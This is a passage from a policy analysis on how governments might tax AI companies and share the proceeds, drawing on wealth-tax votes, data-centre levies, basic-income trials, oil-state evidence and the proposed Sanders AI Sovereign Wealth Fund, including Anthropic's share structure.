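The ownership column is less reliable than the revenue column. Foreign ownership rises because the countries in this version of the model do not trade goods, so the AI company can spend its fees only on buying local businesses. Wossnig accepts that with trade, 69% would be one end of a range. The size of the fee is also an assumption, drawn from research on markups in other industries, and the fee would shrink if competition between AI companies lowered prices. The ranking of the taxes is more believable than any of the percentages.

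Even the ranking is bad news for importing countries, because both of the taxes that work are hard to use. Canada gave up one kind under pressure, and treaties usually cap the other at a rate between the low single digits and the mid-teens, well below the 30% in the model.

The same model's results are more hopeful for a country that owns its AI companies. The fee stays in the country but makes wealth there less equal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, ends at about 0.60 instead of 0.54. A yearly 5% wealth tax brings it back down, because the owners live where the government can tax them. This assumes that most of them stay. In the model, about 2% of household wealth moves abroad for each percentage point of tax, and California got evidence in 2026 of how its own billionaires would react.

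### Can money defeat the law?

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on Californians worth more than $1 billion. Voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2%, after opponents spent $378 million. The headline of Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, attributes the defeat to that spending. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets in future. Legislators cannot override the ban, but another ballot measure could, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

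Opponents outspent supporters ten to one and won by under six points, so the money may well have decided the result. But the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the state's main teachers' union also opposed the tax, and their influence can't be separated from that of the spending. In the same election, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado's adopted higher rates for high earners, and Californians extended a tax on incomes above $371,000. ABC News points out that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny by comparison. Those measures also taxed income, which voters may find more familiar than a tax on what people own, so either the spending or the type of tax could explain the different results.

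The evidence on people leaving is stronger, though its meaning is disputed. The tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. In *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, Jaros and Rauh (2026) found that publicly confirmed departures had already removed 28.6% of the wealth the tax was meant to cover. They expected the tax to raise about $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion its supporters projected. After subtracting the future income tax lost when people left, they estimated that the state would end up $38.9 billion worse off.

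That last figure implies about $69 billion of lost income tax in today's money. California's billionaires pay between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion of income tax a year, so the loss equals 12 to 21 years of payments from all of them, including those who stayed. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many more would leave, how fast their payments would have grown and whether they would ever come back. The tax's designers reply that the calculation assumes losses that won't last (Lin, 2026, *California's billionaire tax could leave the state $39 billion poorer*). Their objection is reasonable for the $39 billion estimate, but it doesn't apply to the departures, which are much larger than the 10% loss of tax base they had allowed for.

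California is also unusually easy to leave, because its billionaires can move to Nevada and keep their citizenship, companies and most of their social ties. A federal wealth tax would probably lose less of its base to people leaving, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges many wealthy people an exit tax when they renounce their citizenship.

The AI industry's election spending achieved less than the billionaires' did. Its super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some of that money cancelled out because Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing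 from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future also lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most, South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind a Republican. The industry had largely retreated by then. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, although most of that money came from crypto.

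Win rates are a poor measure of influence, however. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the crypto committees' power to politicians' fear of them, and a politician who is afraid may never propose a tax. None of these races was a vote on taxing AI, but they do show that money on this scale can't reliably determine who sits in Congress.

Tax bills can pass the Senate with fewer votes than other laws that the industry dislikes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax changes by simple majority through budget reconciliation. In a poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states support new taxes on AI and large technology companies, but the resulting bills have so far had only a handful of sponsors.

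### What a company cannot take with it

A large AI company needs land, chips, cooling water and an enormous amount of electricity, and it must get permission for much of this from local officials. Governments can therefore tax these resources or withhold permission to use them. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across the country on the day the super PACs lost in South Carolina.

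Lawmakers in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, have gone further by approving what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use, according to Faivre and Cen. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond by looking for places with lower taxes, including abroad. That risk limits how high the rate can be set, but it applies mostly to data centres that have not been built yet, because a finished one with its own grid connection is very hard to move.

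Customers are even harder to move. A company can run its model in Iceland and own it through an Irish company, but if it sells to American hospitals, that revenue still comes from the United States. This is why Altman's test for companies that move offshore used their American revenue, and why taxes on sales do better than taxes on data centres in Wossnig's simulation.

If a company owes tax on its American sales and refuses to pay, the Internal Revenue Service can, after giving notice, seize its bank deposits and property without going to court first. It can also take money that customers owe the company. Executives who deliberately evade tax can go to prison. Faivre and Cen see the existing tax system as one of the main advantages of taxing AI, since companies already know how to file and governments already know how to audit them. A foreign company with no American assets would be harder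 to collect from, although the government could still require its American customers to withhold the tax from their payments.

Norway has shown that a state can take most of the profit from very profitable companies. In 1975, after the oil price had quadrupled, it added a special tax on petroleum profits to its ordinary corporate tax, and the combined rate is now 78%. Oil companies still drill there, for several reasons. The state controls the seabed and decides who may drill. Officials set the oil prices that companies must use for tax, so a company gains nothing by selling cheaply to its own foreign subsidiary. The state also shares the costs. In a simplified example, if a company spends $100 million on a field that later brings in $150 million, the state bears $78 million of the cost and takes $117 million of the income. The company puts in $22 million and gets back $33 million, so it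 still earns 50% on its own money.

Only part of this approach would work for AI. Official prices could work for AI services that companies sell to their own subsidiaries. Sharing the costs would be expensive at present, because the government would be refunding 78% of the losses of companies that lose billions. The biggest difference is that an AI company that withdraws from a country loses its customers there but keeps its model, while an oil company that leaves Norway has to leave the oil behind. No large AI company could give up the US or EU market, but it could give up a small country's, so a small country would be unwise to start with a 78% rate.

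### When the state needs the company

The argument from dependence is older than AI. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials defer to business even when nobody threatens them, because jobs and growth depend on private investment and a government that frightens investors may lose the next election. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer made the related argument that the largest technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence.

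By this argument, a government that built its air defence, tax administration and cyber security around one company's models would struggle to tax that company. Replacing the models would take years, and rivals abroad would keep advancing in the meantime. If the company hinted that a new tax would delay its next model, ministers would have to weigh the revenue against weaker national defences. The usual penalties, such as seizing the company's computers or jailing its engineers, would be hard to use because they would shut down the models the government needed.

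This forecast has little direct evidence behind it. No government appears to have dropped a tax because an AI company threatened to withhold a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, which is evidence that the government has leverage over the company, at least for now. The US government defends its technology companies against foreign taxes, which could reflect dependence on them but could equally be ordinary trade politics.

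A state can usually tax a supplier even when it has no other source. The United States can buy its F-35 fighter jets only from Lockheed Martin, which still pays its taxes. Lockheed Martin is more likely to use its strong position to charge more for the aircraft, and an AI company might similarly get a generous contract or a bill that the government quietly leaves uncollected. The AI company also needs things that only the state can provide, from power lines to courts that stop employees from stealing the model.

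A company could plausibly refuse outright to pay the tax if its AI were far ahead of every other, the government had failed to maintain alternatives, and the company could operate without the state's protection. Several companies now sell competing models, so a government in a dispute with one could buy from another. It would be in a much weaker position if it waited to pass the tax until only one supplier was left.

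## Would cash payments or public shares give citizens control?

A government that has collected money from AI companies can pay citizens cash or hold shares in the companies on their behalf. Cash would replace some lost wages but give citizens no say over what the companies do. Shares can carry votes, so a large enough public stake could change a company's decisions. That works only if the founders have not kept most of the votes and whoever votes the public's shares answers to the public.

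### What the cash trials found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Altman founded and helped to fund, ran a trial from 2020 to 2023 (The 19th, 2024). It paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The latest version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' income from other sources was about $2,000 a year lower than the comparison group's, a loss of about 17 cents for every dollar they received. The first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), put the loss at $1,500 and found a 2-percentage-point fall in labour market participation. Recipients reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but Vivalt and colleagues found that it then returned to the comparison group's level.

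A German trial had more encouraging results. It paid 122 of its almost 1,700 participants €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024, according to the Frankfurt School, one of the institutions involved. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people worked, and only a small shift to part-time work that could have been due to chance. Recipients also had better mental health and were more satisfied at work.

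The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Two percentage points of 122 people is two or three people, so the German trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the American one. The German participants also already had jobs, whereas 42% of the American participants were out of work at the start, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review.

Neither trial can show what a permanent national payment would do. People who know that the money will stop in three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, and a few thousand recipients are too few to affect wages or rents. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million adults would cost $3 trillion a year. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 122 American pilots that paid out a total of $481 million between 2017 and 2025, which would fund the national payment for less than an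 hour and a half. The two trials also didn't test the effects of raising taxes to fund the payments, or the political effects of making recipients depend on a government funded by AI companies.

### A government that needs its citizens less

Governments have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is much of the reason states have paid attention to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect taxes from AI companies instead of workers. If AI also took over administration and policing, officials and soldiers could no longer block a policy by refusing to carry it out. Even if nobody seized power, citizens would still have votes but could no longer put much pressure on the government through strikes or tax revolts.

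Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Its title refers to the resource curse, the idea that a state with plenty of oil can prosper without investing in its people. Drago and Laine fear that transformative AI would give every government and large company that option. A basic income would keep people fed but leave them dependent on whoever controlled the payments. Drago and Laine would rather develop AI that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

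Pensioners are a good counterexample. They produce little taxable output and live partly on state payments, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers still sustain the system in which pensioners vote, and that nobody has seen elections survive for long without that support. The disagreement is over whether votes would still influence a government that no longer needed the voters for anything else.

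### Evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest test. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money weakens demands for representation by letting rulers keep taxes low and spending high, and that it also pays for their security forces.

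Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can't separate the effect of oil from whatever else made these countries autocratic. Saudi Arabia's monarchy, for instance, is older than its oil industry. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing resource income did not make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm does appear in the same data after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits.

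The evidence best supports the claim that oil money has helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while taxing oil profits heavily.

Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy once governments had the money, which is a problem for supporters of AI taxes. In a country with weak elections, taxing AI companies more could strengthen the government against its own citizens. The oil comparison may also understate the danger, since even Saudi Arabia needs human police officers and engineers, whom AI might replace.

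### Alaska's dividend

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). That is too little to live on, but the dividend is the best evidence on the effects of a permanent payment to everyone. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points.

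Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so residents receive the dividend while paying the state little from their wages. They have defended it strongly, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on state government. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend has to compete for funding each year like any other spending. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger payments. Legislators repeatedly approved less than Dunleavy wanted.

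Alaskans could therefore punish politicians over the dividend but could not guarantee its size. The dividend also gave them no vote inside the oil companies and did not make them keen to tax the industry. In 2020, about 58% of voters rejected higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields, after a campaign in which the companies heavily outspent their opponents.

### The Sanders bill

Universal basic capital would give everyone part ownership of companies or other assets, instead of cash alone. Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would do this collectively through a public fund. Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Newer companies would owe it when they reached that size.

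The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In their version, described in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, companies would pay by issuing new shares. A company with 1,000 shares would have to issue another 1,000 for the public to own half of it.

Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the two could not share officers or directors. That would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine.

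A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no party could hold more than four seats, and places would be reserved for people representing labour, privacy, AI safety, public safety and fund management. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the summary does not rank these goals. Sanders told reporters he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

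Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the stake at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value every year, for direct payments and public services. If all of it went to direct payments:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

The fund could not sell its shares, so the $350 billion would have to come from company dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so they would also have to pay the other shareholders $350 billion. The total of $700 billion a year would exceed the roughly $630 billion in dividends that all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. Many AI companies pay no dividend at all. A heading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads "There Will Be No Dividends", and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not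 profitable. The commission could use its votes to demand dividends, but the companies would then have less money for chips and research.

Sanders's office adds that AI companies, rather than the government, would bear the loss if the companies lost value. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the $1,030 would still fall by half if share prices did.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the fund sell shares regularly, and they think its stake would stay large enough to keep its influence. This is too optimistic if sales have to cover the whole payment. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to a quarter in about 14 years.

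### Reaching half slowly

A gentler equity tax could take a small slice each year. Altman's American Equity Fund would have collected 2.5% annually, but citizens could have sold their shares. If a public fund kept all of them instead, its stake would grow like this:

public stake after n years = 1 − 0.975ⁿ

The public would own 22% of a company after 10 years, 40% after 20 and just over half after 28. Reaching these stakes would take longer if the company also kept issuing shares to investors and employees.

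Investors would have time to adjust, and voters could change the rate if the tax did harm. But public ownership would grow slowly. If transformative AI arrived ten years after the tax began, the public would have less than a quarter of the shares when the most important decisions came up.

### Shares without votes

Even half the shares might not give the public control, because companies can separate ownership from voting. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 to sell shares to the public is a clear example. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe five classes:

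| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | One share, held by the founders' company | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
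| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

A public fund could own every Class A share and still lose an ordinary vote to the founders' single share. Issuing more stock does not dilute that share, so a fund that received a 2.5% yearly tax in Class A stock could never outvote it, even after 28 years. The Sanders bill tries to avoid this by making companies pay in exact proportion to their existing equity. But nobody can hand over half of a single share, so the Treasury would need a special rule for it.

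The founders' power has limits. If a majority of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and they lose those votes once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses most of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and none of these groups answers to the electorate.

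Like Anthropic, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, does not divide control in proportion to equity. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk was set to have 79% of the control with 42% of the equity.

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. At the $83 share price that Anthropic (2026) announced for its public offering, the first 5% is worth about $70 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) raises the possibility of large donations or direct payments to particular groups. However, the shares are non-voting and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the public could receive a lot of money without being able to direct the fund or the company.

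### Objections to a state shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company may be reluctant to regulate it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose argument Leddy reports, points out that the government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion and cut each person's yearly payment by about $100. Ethan Zuckerman likewise warns that a fund could protect AI companies from regulation and competition, in Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

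This conflict doesn't always stop governments from acting. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, an essay that opposes Altman's offer, concedes that Britain has promoted electric cars despite earning tax from fossil fuels, and that cigarettes are both taxed and tightly controlled.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think private deals are more dangerous than a law, because a company could give the president shares in return for weaker regulation. The bill would set the same terms for every company and impose conflict-of-interest rules on the commissioners. These terms and rules would guard well against secret bargaining, but the Treasury and every household would still gain from high share prices.

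A president might also use the votes to punish critics or reward friends. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission is modelled on the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve long terms so that presidents can't easily control them. How well this works would depend on whether a president could fire the commissioners. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, and described the Federal Reserve as a special case. A commission that votes shares in private companies might not get the same treatment. But presidents already have power over AI companies without any shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the executive branch forcing Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

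The bill's greatest weakness is its effect on investment. A company would owe nothing with $199 million of AI sales but half its stock with $200 million. Anyone funding a start-up would expect to lose half of a successful investment, so they would pay less for the shares or invest elsewhere. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move offshore. The bill has rules against that, but they can't stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

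Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the cost falls on shareholders, who can best afford it, and that companies would gain a predictable legal framework. To show that governments may collect taxes in kind, they cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland take 10% of the empty shells from oyster packers. Losing empty shells is unlikely to have discouraged anyone from packing oysters. A low annual tax rate would address the objection better than this legal precedent does.

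### What the public wants

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported legislation that would make AI companies hand over half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the 849 people told only that a senator had proposed it, and 64% among the 841 told that the senator was Sanders. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

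Much of this support is weak. Only 21% of those who did not see Sanders's name were strongly in favour, and the question did not mention voting rights, the commission or any effect on investment. In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, which would not require the public to own any shares.
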